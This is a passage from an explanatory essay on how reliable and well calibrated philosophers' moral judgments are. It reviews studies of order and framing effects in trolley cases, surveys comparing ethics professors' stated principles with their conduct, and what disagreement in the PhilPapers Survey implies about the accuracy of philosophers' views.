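The shift was 30 points among ethics specialists and 10 points among other philosophers. This doesn't show that specialising in ethics makes people easier to sway, because the comparison included only 99 specialists, the difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers made many such comparisons. The larger comparison, between philosophers and other academics, is more reliable. The researchers had a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference in the order effect and found none, apart from a weak trend towards smaller effects in philosophers.

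Extra thinking time made no detectable difference to the order and framing effects either. Participants in the reflection group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others. Reflection did change their opinions, since they were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% against 54%). Philosophers spend much longer than 98 seconds on a journal article, however, so the result may not apply to longer reflection.

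### Philosophers who said their opinions were stable

Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't ask how confident people were, but their results limit how confident the ethics specialists could reasonably have been. In one order, 26% of the specialists gave the two trolley cases the same rating, and in the other order 56% did, an average of 41%. Suppose that the cases either are or are not morally equivalent, and that giving them the same rating amounts to saying that they are. Then an average of 41% of the specialists were wrong if the cases are not equivalent, and 59% were wrong if they are. At least 41% of the verdicts were therefore wrong, so average confidence above 59% would have been too high.

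Most of that error comes from ordinary disagreement, which would exist in either order. The order effect alone gives a weaker limit. At least 30% of the specialists would have given a different verdict in the other order, so at least half that share, or 15% of verdicts, must have been wrong. Average confidence above 85% would therefore have been too high. Both limits are rough, because a person can give two acts the same score on a seven-point scale while thinking one slightly worse.

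At the end of the experiment, philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect said whether they had already had a stable opinion about them. Forty percent of all the philosophers said they had. Their ratings shifted with order no less than those of the other philosophers, and if anything tended to shift more. The same was true of the 20% who claimed expertise on these topics. For the disaster cases, 26% claimed a stable opinion and 13% claimed expertise, and neither group's ratings were steadier than those of the other philosophers.

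This finding is the closest to calibration, because a philosopher who calls her opinion stable is in effect predicting that the order of two cases won't change it. These predictions did not help identify who would be swayed. Participants would not have discovered their mistakes from their own experience, because each saw the trolley cases in only one order.

These subgroups were smaller, so a modest advantage for people with stable opinions could have gone undetected. "Stable" is also vague. A philosopher might call her opinion stable because she has long accepted a theory, even though she would not give the same rating on a seven-point scale every time. Some people may also be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable.

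*On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies in which people who were not professional philosophers judged cases in different orders and said how confident they were in each judgment. As Rini describes the results, the order of the cases was less likely to affect judgments that people held with high confidence. Wright drew the more encouraging conclusion that people have some awareness of which intuitions are stable and can use it to guard against bias.

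Both results could be right, because they answer different questions. Wright asked people about particular judgments, and some cases are clearer than others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with one another on the same few cases. Someone who is certain that torturing a cat for fun is wrong but unsure about eating meat may know which of these opinions is less stable, without knowing whether her opinion about meat is less stable than her colleague's. Even in Wright's studies, a link between confidence and stability shows only discrimination, meaning that people are more confident in their more stable judgments. It doesn't show whether someone who is 90% confident should be 70% confident instead.

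### Why familiar cases produced new answers

Rini was puzzled that the 2012 study found order effects in philosophers at all, because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what she thinks about it and give the same answer whatever the order of the cases. This should be true even if training does not improve intuitions.

Rini considers four explanations:

1. Some participants were not really experts.
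2. They answered too quickly to notice that the cases were familiar.
3. They had never formed an opinion, and the survey forced them to produce one.
4. They had formed opinions before, but those opinions changed from one occasion to the next.

Rini argues that the first three explanations don't weaken the expertise defence, and that the fourth threatens it only if the philosophers didn't know their opinions were unstable. Defenders rely on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which a person holds steadily and with confidence, so a philosopher who knows that her judgment about the trolley problem wavers won't base a theory on that judgment.

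The 2015 study was partly a response to an early version of this argument. It weakens the first two explanations, since philosophers who claimed expertise shifted as much as others, and so did those who had to slow down. The finding on stable opinions counts against the comforting version of the fourth. The third explanation is harder to dismiss. In a large survey of professional philosophers that Rini cites, only 47.9% simply accepted or rejected switching the trolley. The rest gave other answers, such as that they leaned one way or that there is no fact of the matter. If a philosopher has no opinion, she has no confidence that could be miscalibrated, and her answer may mean little.

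Rini also notes that order probably affected only a minority. On the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the gap between the two orders in 2012 was 42 percentage points for philosophers as a whole and, in Rini's figures, 34 points for ethics specialists. Rini treats these as the shares of people who were swayed, but they are minimums, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. As Rini accepts, this offers individual philosophers little reassurance. They can't tell by introspection whether they belong to the minority, so they might need someone to test them.

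Schwitzgebel adds that one experiment tests only one kind of influence. A philosopher who resists order effects may be susceptible to other biases, and a long argument can depend on several judgments, any of which may be unstable.

### Whether an order effect could be rational

An order effect is a sign of error only if order is irrelevant. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) argues that researchers have often confused ordering effects with updating effects, in which people judge the second case differently because they learned something from the first. A genuine ordering effect, in the paper's terms, remains when people give their judgments after seeing all the cases.

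Suppose Ruth reads Push first and decides that it is seriously wrong to kill one person to save five. She then notices that Switch also involves killing one to save five, so she condemns it too. If she had read Switch first, she would have approved of it before noticing the similarity. Her rating of Switch would depend on the order, but the rating she gave after reading Push would rest on more reflection. This could explain even the change in how many people rate the two cases the same, because participants rated each case as they came to it.

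There is some evidence that people do learn from such cases. Horne and colleagues used a dilemma about organ transplants to change people's moral beliefs, and reported that a single counterexample could have a lasting effect.

Schwitzgebel replies that trained philosophers are unlikely to learn anything in a few minutes that would justify changing their minds about a famous problem. In the 2015 study, 77% of philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect. He also points to the 2012 question about the doctrine, which participants answered after reading every case. The gap between 62% and 46% is therefore an ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition.

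That gap is the best evidence against the learning explanation, but it did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch came first and 62% if it came second, a difference that chance easily explains. The new study differed from the original in several ways. The disaster cases came between the trolley cases and the question, half of the participants were told to reflect, and a third of the philosophers knew about earlier research on philosophers' answers. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones. Their figures were 55% and 54%, but the group was too small to rule out a gap of 16 points.

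Another result from 2015 does suggest that irrelevant details of a case can influence philosophers' general principles. The researchers asked whether it is better or worse to harm one person face to face than in a less personal way, when the harm helps several others. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% answered "better", compared with 22% of those who had read Push. This is not an order effect, because the two groups had read different cases.

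Horne and Livengood also warn that rejecting every judgment that depends on order would mean rejecting far too much. They cite studies of order effects in taste tests, judgments of duration and jurors' verdicts, and argue that the same standard would rule out memory and perception. Schwitzgebel agrees that an order effect by itself is no reason to discard a whole kind of judgment. He thinks the decision should depend on how large and how common such effects are.

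The learning explanation doesn't work for the framing effect, because the figures of 32% and 79% come from the first disaster each philosopher read, before any of them had seen the other wording. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". It would then make sense to prefer the safe programme under the "saved" wording and the risky one under the "die" wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that these preferences should then have been just as strong in the second disaster, and that experts on framing effects would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

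There is also a more modest excuse for the philosophers. Each programme saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. She has to pick one, and a slight difference in wording may decide it. Her choice would then be arbitrary but not a moral mistake, though she would be wrong to feel strongly that the programme she picked was the right one.

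### Other biases

Another possible influence is whether philosophers imagine doing the act themselves, which Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested in *Moral intuitions*. By Rini's account, 36% of philosophers endorsed flipping the switch when they imagined themselves as the bystander, compared with 9% when they imagined someone else. Lay people shifted in the opposite direction.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases, including this one. They found no clear sign of it in either group and think it probably isn't real.

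In another of their cases, a man called Carl is standing on a pier while a shark swims towards five swimmers. Carl can draw the shark away by making loud noises, but a fisherman is in the path it would then take. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed instead.

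Across all five tests, irrelevant features influenced both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. On individual tests, Horvath and Wiegmann found that philosophers were less biased in the shark case and in a version of the disease problem. The wording of the shark case had a significant effect only on lay people, but the disease problem still produced a clear framing effect in philosophers.

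The advantage in the shark case is doubtful. Wiegmann told Schwitzgebel that it would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing several biases, although he expected it to replicate. The advantage on the disease problem would survive the correction, but the 2015 study found framing effects at least as large in philosophers as in other people, and nobody has explained why the results differ.

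One reader suggested that lay people may have responded reasonably to the wording. They might take talk of killing to mean that Carl wants the fisherman dead, and acts done in order to kill are usually wrong. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests such a motive, so lay people who read one into it were misinterpreting the case. On that account, the philosophers' advantage would be that they read carefully, which is useful but far from enough to show that they know what Carl should do.

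*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tests the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that people would accept pushing the heavy man if the story offered more choices. For example, the bystander might also be able to send the train down a track where it would kill two people. Pushing one man may then look like the least bad way to intervene, but the extra option does not change the choice between pushing him and doing nothing. In the experiment, adding irrelevant options raised people's ratings of pushing the man, and expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people. The effect depends on the details of the story, because in an earlier study, *When killing the heavy man seems right*, Unger's own version had no significant effect and the researchers found one only after adapting it.

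Some professionals seem to resist loaded wording. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 other people. Gruesome descriptions of harm influenced the judges and attorneys less, but they overestimated the damage when the harm was intentional, as the other participants did. Legal work may teach people to discount gruesome language, or people who are less easily upset may choose criminal law.

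Results like these are a reason to judge philosophers' expertise one bias at a time. In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) think that the expertise defence can partly succeed if its defenders say more precisely what kind of expertise they mean. Horvath and Wiegmann also allow for a limited version, but they point out that philosophers can't tell which biases they resist without experiments, which the original defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

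### Tests over a longer period

Rini recommends putting the same cases to the same philosophers at two different times, asking how confident they are in each judgment, and allowing the answer "no settled view". This would show directly whether confident judgments last, whereas most existing experiments compare different people and infer that individuals would have changed. New data may come from Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe, who in July were recruiting philosophers for a study of intuitions and expertise (Bauer 2026, *Survey*).

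Order may also have influenced the field itself. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that his colleagues accept turning the trolley in some complicated variants partly because they first saw those variants alongside Switch. He showed his undergraduates a case like Push before one of the variants, and most of those who gave an opinion rejected killing the one person in both. Schwitzgebel calls this an interesting conjecture, but he and Cushman had already taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

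Trolley cases may be too contrived to reveal much about moral judgment. Outside experiments, philosophers rarely judge one case after another without any context. They can also reread a case, discuss it with critics and change their minds before publishing. Schwitzgebel partly sympathizes with the complaint that the cases are artificial, which is one reason most of his research on ethics professors concerns how they behave.

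## Ethics professors' principles compared with their conduct

Philosophers' judgments about imaginary cases shift with the order and wording of the cases, but ethicists might still be better than other people at living by their principles. Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, looked for evidence of this by surveying professors in five US states. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports replies from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors in other departments, a response rate of 58%.

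The professors first rated various actions from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), with 5 as neutral. They then answered questions about their own conduct. The online version of the survey had no back button, so those who took it couldn't soften their ratings after seeing the later questions.

The researchers could check some of the answers against state voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Over almost a year, they had also sent each professor up to three emails that appeared to come from students, asking about things like office hours. They had to rely on the professors' own reports about eating meat and keeping in contact with their mothers.

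| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given, among donors | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Voting regularly is good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
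| Not consistently answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Test emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Not contacting one's mother monthly is bad | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| No contact with her for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |

Ethicists had stricter principles about meat and charity, but their conduct was much like other professors'. They did report eating fewer meals with meat per week (4.1, compared with 4.6 for other philosophers and 5.3 for other professors). They were also more likely to say they ate none (27%, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors). Schwitzgebel and Rust trusted the question about the last evening meal more because it is harder to fudge.

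The contrast between 60% and 37% makes the ethicists look more inconsistent than they were. Of the ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. For professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%. If ethicists had simply behaved like the professors outside philosophy who shared their opinion, the share who had eaten meat would have been:

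0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51% ≈ 34%

The actual figure was 37%, so having more people who condemn meat should have lowered the total only modestly. The survey was also too small to measure such a difference well. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014), the 95% confidence interval for the difference between ethicists and professors outside philosophy runs from 18.5 points lower to 2.2 points higher. Ethicists condemned meat more often than other philosophers did but were no less likely to have eaten it.

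The results for charity are also mixed. Leaving out those who answered zero, ethicists thought the typical professor should give 5.9% of income, compared with 4.8% in both other groups. But when the researchers offered half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, 59% of ethicists replied with or without the offer. Among other philosophers, 67% replied with the offer and 59% without it.

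Schwitzgebel and Rust later combined 17 measures of conduct, including talking during conference presentations and failing to pay conference fees. Giving each measure equal weight, they found that ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

### How well professors knew their own conduct

The records provide a check on what the professors believed about themselves, which is the part of the research closest to calibration.

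About half of the professors claimed to answer every email from a student. Among 122 of them who had certainly received all three of the researchers' test emails, only 31% answered all three. According to a related result that BioEdge quotes from *Ethicists' and Non-Ethicists' Responsiveness to Student Emails* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013), professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64.3% of the test emails on average.

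A professor who believes she answers 98% of such emails should be 98% confident she answered any particular one. By this measure, the professors were overconfident by about 34 points, compared with 3 for the forecasters in the IARPA tournament. The true figure may be lower, because some professors said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised. Some may also have knowingly exaggerated, which would be dishonesty rather than poor calibration.

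Ethicists did no better than the others. The correlation between claimed and actual replies was 0.13 for ethicists, 0.06 for other philosophers and 0.26 for other professors, so the claims were a poor guide to who actually answered. Ethicists who condemned ignoring students more strongly tended to say they answered more emails (a correlation of 0.38), but the researchers found no reliable link between the strength of that view and their actual replies.

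Professors also overreported membership in the APA. Of the philosophers who responded to the survey, 78% said they were members, but only 68% were on its membership list. Among respondents not on the list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of other philosophers had said they were members, a difference that could be due to chance.

The professors were much more accurate about voting than about answering students' emails, possibly because people remember going to vote in a presidential election, whereas an ignored email is easy to forget and the student may never complain. Almost everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so. The 88 professors with complete records since 2000 reported 9.2 votes on average but had cast 10.6. Like Tetlock's experts, the professors may have been overconfident where they got little feedback.

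Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted suspicious answers, such as saying one eats meat at no more than three meals a week but also saying one ate it the previous evening. Some of these answers must have been true, but the count still allows a comparison between groups. In both groups of philosophers, 56% gave at least one suspicious answer. Philosophers who gave two or more condemned dishonest survey answers more strongly than the other philosophers did.

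These checks concern facts about the professors' own lives, so a professor could be badly wrong about how she handles her email and still be well calibrated about the ethics of eating meat. But if she wrongly thinks she lives by a principle, she won't see that she needs to explain why her conduct departs from it.

### The survey in German-speaking countries

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. But their principles were not consistently stricter, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors in other fields.

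The clearest difference in conduct was in eating meat. German-speaking ethicists condemned it more strongly than their colleagues did and also reported doing it less. About 30% said they were vegetarian, close to the American figure of 27%.

Klugman, in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, points out that the new study did not independently check what people reported. This matters for meat because the American professors seem to have understated how much they ate. Of those who reported one meal with meat per week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when the figure should have been 14% at most. But American ethicists understated it no more than other professors did, so there is no particular reason to think false reports explain the German-speaking ethicists' advantage.

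Klugman also objects that the list of behaviours is arbitrary and that people may fall short for reasons they can't control. The American researchers allowed for some of these reasons, for example by leaving out people who were ineligible to give blood.

### Why people fall short of their principles

Suppose Ruth is an ethicist who condemned meat in the survey but had eaten lamb the night before. The simplest explanation is weakness of will. This is plausible for meat and charity, where living up to a principle means giving up pleasure or money. It is less plausible for organ donation, because agreeing to be a donor takes very little willpower. Sixty percent of ethicists thought it bad not to have a donor symbol on one's driving licence, compared with 42% of professors outside philosophy, but 68% of the ethicists and 69% of the non-philosophers had one. If weakness of will is the explanation,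 people should regret their lapses and have fewer of them when the right choice is easy, for example when a canteen serves vegetarian food by default.

Ruth may instead have overstated her belief to give an answer that other ethicists respect, since many of her colleagues condemn eating meat. The survey asked only how bad eating meat is. To test this explanation, the researchers would also need to ask how sure she is and compare signed answers with anonymous ones.

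An ethics professor may also sincerely hold a demanding standard without thinking she is obliged to meet it. The rating scale ran from bad to good, with no option for "permissible" or "required". Ethicists' average rating for eating meat was 4.0, only one point below neutral. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes someone who relaxes on the sofa while his spouse washes the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, but wonders whether it is permissible to stay where he is. Reflection could make people good at judging what is permissible without making them do more than that. A researcher could examine this by asking separately whether an act is bad and whether it is forbidden.

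On a less charitable view, ethicists use their skill in reasoning to excuse what they were going to do anyway. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral reasoning mostly justifies conclusions people have already reached by intuition or emotion, cites the research on ethicists as support. If ethicists adjust their principles to suit their habits, their principles should match their conduct unusually well. The results for voting fit this prediction. Ethicists voted as often as the other groups, but the correlation between people's opinion of voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. The results for charity go the other way. The correlation between what people thought a professor should give and what they said they gave was 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for other professors. Across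 all the measures, the three groups hardly differed in how closely their principles matched their conduct.

An ethicist who wanted an excuse for eating lamb would also be unlikely to condemn eating meat in the first place. But one who already believed it was wrong could still make exceptions, perhaps by telling herself that the lamb was already cooked.

Rust and Schwitzgebel decline to choose among the explanations they consider. They also suggest that reasoning may improve conduct about as often as it excuses misconduct, or that people with weaker moral feelings may be drawn to ethics and use reasoning to compensate. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. A better study would follow philosophy students for years, starting before they specialise, and record their principles, confidence and conduct. If Ruth's principle softened after each lapse, she would probably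 be making excuses, but weakness of will would be more likely if it stayed firm and she regretted the lapses.

Only the second explanation, that Ruth overstated her belief, directly suggests that the confidence she expresses is too high. A person can fail to follow a principle and still be right to be sure of it. A doctor who smokes may be 99% sure that smoking causes cancer, and her habit doesn't give her a reason to be less sure. Likewise, Ruth's dinner has no bearing on whether eating meat is wrong. It even suggests that she didn't adopt the principle for her own convenience. If she had talked herself into approving of meat because she likes lamb, her conduct would match her principle, but she would have less reason to trust it.

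### Teaching students about the ethics of meat

The surveys can't show what studying ethics does to people, because ethicists chose their field. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020). They assigned some students to study the ethics of eating meat and the others to study charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Without telling the students beforehand, the researchers then examined anonymised records of what students bought with their campus meal cards.

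*Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, from Daily Nous, reports that after a single lesson on the ethics of eating meat, meat's share of students' meal-plan purchases fell from 52% to 45%, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring. Students who had studied charity showed no such drop, so a change in the menu or the season is unlikely to explain it.

The same researchers found a similar effect in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021). Its 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a video with factory farm footage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also cite an independent study by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it.

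These experiments are good evidence that teaching ethics can change conduct, which counts against the view that moral reflection has no practical effect. It is less clear that the arguments caused the change. In the first experiment, the video or other students' opinions may have mattered more, and the researchers disagree about this. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that they chose meat as the topic partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. A professor who has held the same opinion for twenty years might therefore be much harder to influence.

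The purchases also can't show whether the students' opinions became more accurate or better calibrated. A lesson built around the best arguments for eating meat might have led them to buy more meat.

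## What disagreement among philosophers implies about their accuracy

Philosophers who contradict each other can't all be right, so their disagreement, unlike their conduct, is evidence of how accurate they are. Even without knowing the right answer to a question, researchers can use the split in philosophers' opinions to work out the largest share who could be right. If the philosophers' average confidence in their answers exceeds that share, they are overconfident as a group.

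### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

In October and November 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey of their profession. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Each respondent answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of another 60.

Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the table counts both together. They could also say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear to answer or that there was no fact of the matter. They could combine answers or write their own. Footbridge is the survey's version of Push, set on a bridge.

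| Question | Larger side | Smaller side | Other answers | Split among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: divert the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% | 23% | 83/17 |
| Footbridge: push the man? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% | 22% | 72/28 |
| Is eating meat permissible? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% | 10% | 52/48 |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% | 5% | 86/14 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% | 7% | 81/19 |

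The "no" figure for meat combines vegetarians (27%) and vegans (18%). The row adds up to more than 100% because some philosophers endorsed more than one answer.

### The limit on accuracy

The limit follows in four steps:

1. A yes-or-no question has one right answer. A share p of the judges answer yes, and the rest, 1 − p, answer no.
2. If "yes" is right, the group's accuracy is p. If "no" is right, it is 1 − p.
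3. Accuracy therefore can't be higher than the larger of the two shares.
4. Overconfidence can't be lower than average confidence minus that larger share.

accuracy ≤ max(p, 1 − p)

overconfidence ≥ conf − max(p, 1 − p)

Philosophers who took a side on Footbridge split 72/28. Suppose they were 85% confident on average. They would be overconfident by at least 85 − 72 = 13 points, and by 57 points if the minority is right. Their expected calibration error would also be at least 13 points, because it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

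The 85% is invented, because Bourget and Chalmers did not ask philosophers how confident they were. Their survey therefore puts an upper limit on accuracy but does not measure overconfidence. "Accept" presumably signals more confidence than "lean towards", but nobody knows what percentages the respondents had in mind. If their average confidence was only 65%, the limit would not show any overconfidence.

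The limit also applies to the group, not to any one philosopher. Suppose the 72% who refuse to push are right and 95% confident, while the 28% who would push are wrong and 59% confident. Average confidence is still 85%, so the group is overconfident by 13 points, but the majority is underconfident.

For several questions, the limit is the average of the separate limits:

(83 + 72 + 52 + 86 + 81) / 5 ≈ 75%

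Philosophers who took sides on all five questions with an average confidence of 85% would therefore be overconfident by at least 10 points. The 10-point minimum assumes that the majority is right on every question. If the majority is wrong about Footbridge alone, average accuracy falls to 66%.

The limit is strictest on the question of eating meat. Anyone who takes a side should be at least 50% confident in it, but an average confidence above 52% among philosophers would be too high. Ruth's 95% confidence may still be justified, but if philosophers on both sides were that sure, they would be badly overconfident as a group.

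The same reasoning works for questions with more than two answers, where accuracy can't exceed the share who chose the most popular answer. Of the philosophers who endorsed exactly one of the three main kinds of moral theory, 38% chose virtue ethics, 32% consequentialism and 30% deontology. If only one of the theories is right, at most 38% of these philosophers can be right.

### What the limit assumes

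The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 6% of respondents said there was no fact of the matter about Switch. If moral truth depends on each person's own values, two philosophers can give opposite answers and both be right, so the limit doesn't apply. But if diverting the trolley is merely permissible, it is false both that one ought to divert it and that one ought not to. Everyone who took a side is then wrong, and their accuracy is far below the limit.

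For their disagreement to imply that some of them are wrong, the philosophers must also have understood the question the same way. A philosopher who thinks capital punishment is permissible in principle doesn't contradict one who thinks it is wrong as governments practise it. About 5% of respondents called Switch too unclear to answer, and 4% said the same of Footbridge. Nine of the philosophers who wrote their own answers to Footbridge used the word "jump", presumably because they thought the bystander should jump instead of pushing someone else.

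Finally, the calculation leaves out everyone who didn't take a side, including the undecided, who may be the best calibrated. PhilPapers counted 9% of respondents as undecided on Footbridge. If they were 50% confident in each answer, including them would lower the minimum overconfidence in the example from 13 points to about 12.

The response rate was low, and men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond, but correcting for sex and specialism changes the limits for Switch and Footbridge by no more than about a point. Philosophers who didn't respond may still differ from those who did in ways that nobody can correct for.

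The limit can depend on how researchers ask the question. In the survey, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, answers to Switch varied with the order of the trolley questions. Of the survey respondents who took a side, 89% would divert the trolley when the questions came in one order and 78% when they came in the other. Bourget and Chalmers checked nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effects, so an effect this strong may be unusual.

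Some of the respondents had also taken the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which comes close to Rini's proposal of asking the same philosophers at two different times. Of those who took a side on Switch, 92% would have diverted the trolley in 2009 and 86% in 2020. This was the largest shift on any of the 30 repeated questions, and it reduced agreement. The totals don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

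### Whether ethicists agree more than other philosophers

If studying ethics leads people to the truth, specialists should agree more than other philosophers do. The next table leaves out people who didn't take a side. The specialists are normative ethicists for the trolley cases and applied ethicists for the other two questions.

| Opinion | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley in Switch | 88% | 82% |
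| Don't push in Footbridge | 76% | 71% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 83% | 76% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% |

On the first three questions, specialists agree slightly more, which raises their limit by 5 to 7 points. On meat, most applied ethicists reject what most other philosophers accept, so one majority must be wrong. The survey found no significant difference between specialists and others on abortion or capital punishment.

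Greater agreement may also have little to do with expertise. In the survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, which is one of the two widest gaps it found. Many of those specialists probably believed in God before they chose the subject. Applied ethicists may likewise have objected to eating meat before they specialised, and a survey of current opinions can't show which came first.

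The five questions are also not independent tests. Belief in God has a correlation of 0.65 with opposition to abortion. In PhilPapers' published results for Footbridge, 48% of philosophers who favoured consequentialism would push the man, compared with 14% of those who rejected it. One mistaken belief about God or moral theory could therefore lead a philosopher to be wrong about several practical questions.

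### Conciliatory and steadfast views

Philosophers disagree about how a person should respond to disagreement. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that eating meat is wrong, and learns that her colleague Daniel thinks it is permissible. Daniel is her epistemic peer, meaning he is as well placed as she is to find the truth. As Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran explain in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments* (2021), the conciliatory view requires Ruth to lower her confidence, while the steadfast view allows her to keep it. Other philosophers hold positions in between.

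A simple calculation supports the conciliatory view. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each answer 80% of such questions correctly and reach their opinions independently.

Ruth right, Daniel wrong: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

Daniel right, Ruth wrong: 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

Once two philosophers know that they disagree, the only possibilities left are that the first is right and the second is wrong, or the reverse. These possibilities are equally likely, so each philosopher has a 50% chance of being right.

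A defender of the steadfast view can reply that this calculation ignores the arguments. If Ruth has listened to Daniel's reasons and found them badly flawed, she has some evidence that he is the one who made a mistake this time. But Daniel may think the same about her reasons.

In the PhilPapers Survey, 70% of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If those philosophers are right, Ruth and Daniel may both be reasonable. But one of them is still wrong, so the limit on accuracy stays the same.

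Conciliation becomes harder to apply when Ruth considers the whole profession. About 56 more respondents accepted eating meat than rejected it. Suppose each philosopher had an independent 60% chance of being right. Each extra vote would then multiply the odds in favour of the larger side by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, 56 extra votes would make the odds that eating meat is permissible 1.5⁵⁶, or about seven billion to one. The same calculation for applied ethicists alone would favour the opposite answer. Philosophers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so their opinions are not independent and neither result is credible. Agreement among AI models trained on similar text raises the same problem.

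### Who counts as a peer

McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, argue that much moral disagreement is not between peers. They were responding to a book by the philosopher Joshua May, who accepts that disagreement among peers can undermine claims to moral knowledge but thinks it is hard to tell who is a peer. McAuliffe and McCullough point out that judging a moral case takes several skills, such as working out what someone intended, predicting the consequences and setting aside one's own interests. On their view, someone who does any of these badly is not the peer of someone who does them all well.

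If they are right, Ruth may not have to give up much confidence. Suppose she is right about 90% of such questions and Daniel about 60%. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. When the two disagree, she is right 36 times out of 42, or about 86% of the time.

McAuliffe and McCullough support their argument with evidence that intelligence and moral opinion are related. In one study they cite, people who scored higher on intelligence at age 10 were more likely at age 30 to support gender equality at work and reject racism, even after the researchers controlled for education. In another, reflective people tended to regard either way of resolving a moral dilemma as permissible, while less reflective people insisted on one. The second result is more directly relevant to confidence because it suggests that better reasoners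 may be less dogmatic about hard cases.

These correlations show what intelligent people tend to believe, but not that their beliefs are true. Nobody can check whether intelligence improves moral accuracy on contested questions. The first study may seem to be evidence that it improves moral accuracy, because few readers will doubt that racism is wrong. McAuliffe and McCullough also treat it as a mistake to regard violations of authority, tradition or purity as wrong in themselves. A religious conservative would reject that standard, and could use a different one to conclude that they are not her peers.

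Their argument also explains little of the disagreement in the PhilPapers Survey. Differences in reasoning ability may plausibly account for some disagreement among the general public. It is much less plausible that the 28% of philosophers who would push the man reason worse than the 72% who would not, since almost all of them are trained in the subject and their moral theories better explain the split.

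McAuliffe and McCullough could answer that what matters is how well someone reasons about the specific question. They accept that intelligent people can use their skill to rationalise what they already want to believe. But then Ruth has to judge how well Daniel reasoned about meat, and if she thinks his conclusion is obviously wrong, she will probably think he reasoned badly.

They also warn against settling moral questions by counting how many educated people hold each view. Some founders of the United States defended slavery with self-interested arguments and false claims about Black people, although others had already argued cogently against it. Benjamin Franklin resisted the abolitionists at first, but changed his mind after considering their arguments and observing Black communities. In cases like this, the minority is right, so the group's accuracy is far below the limit implied by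 its disagreement.

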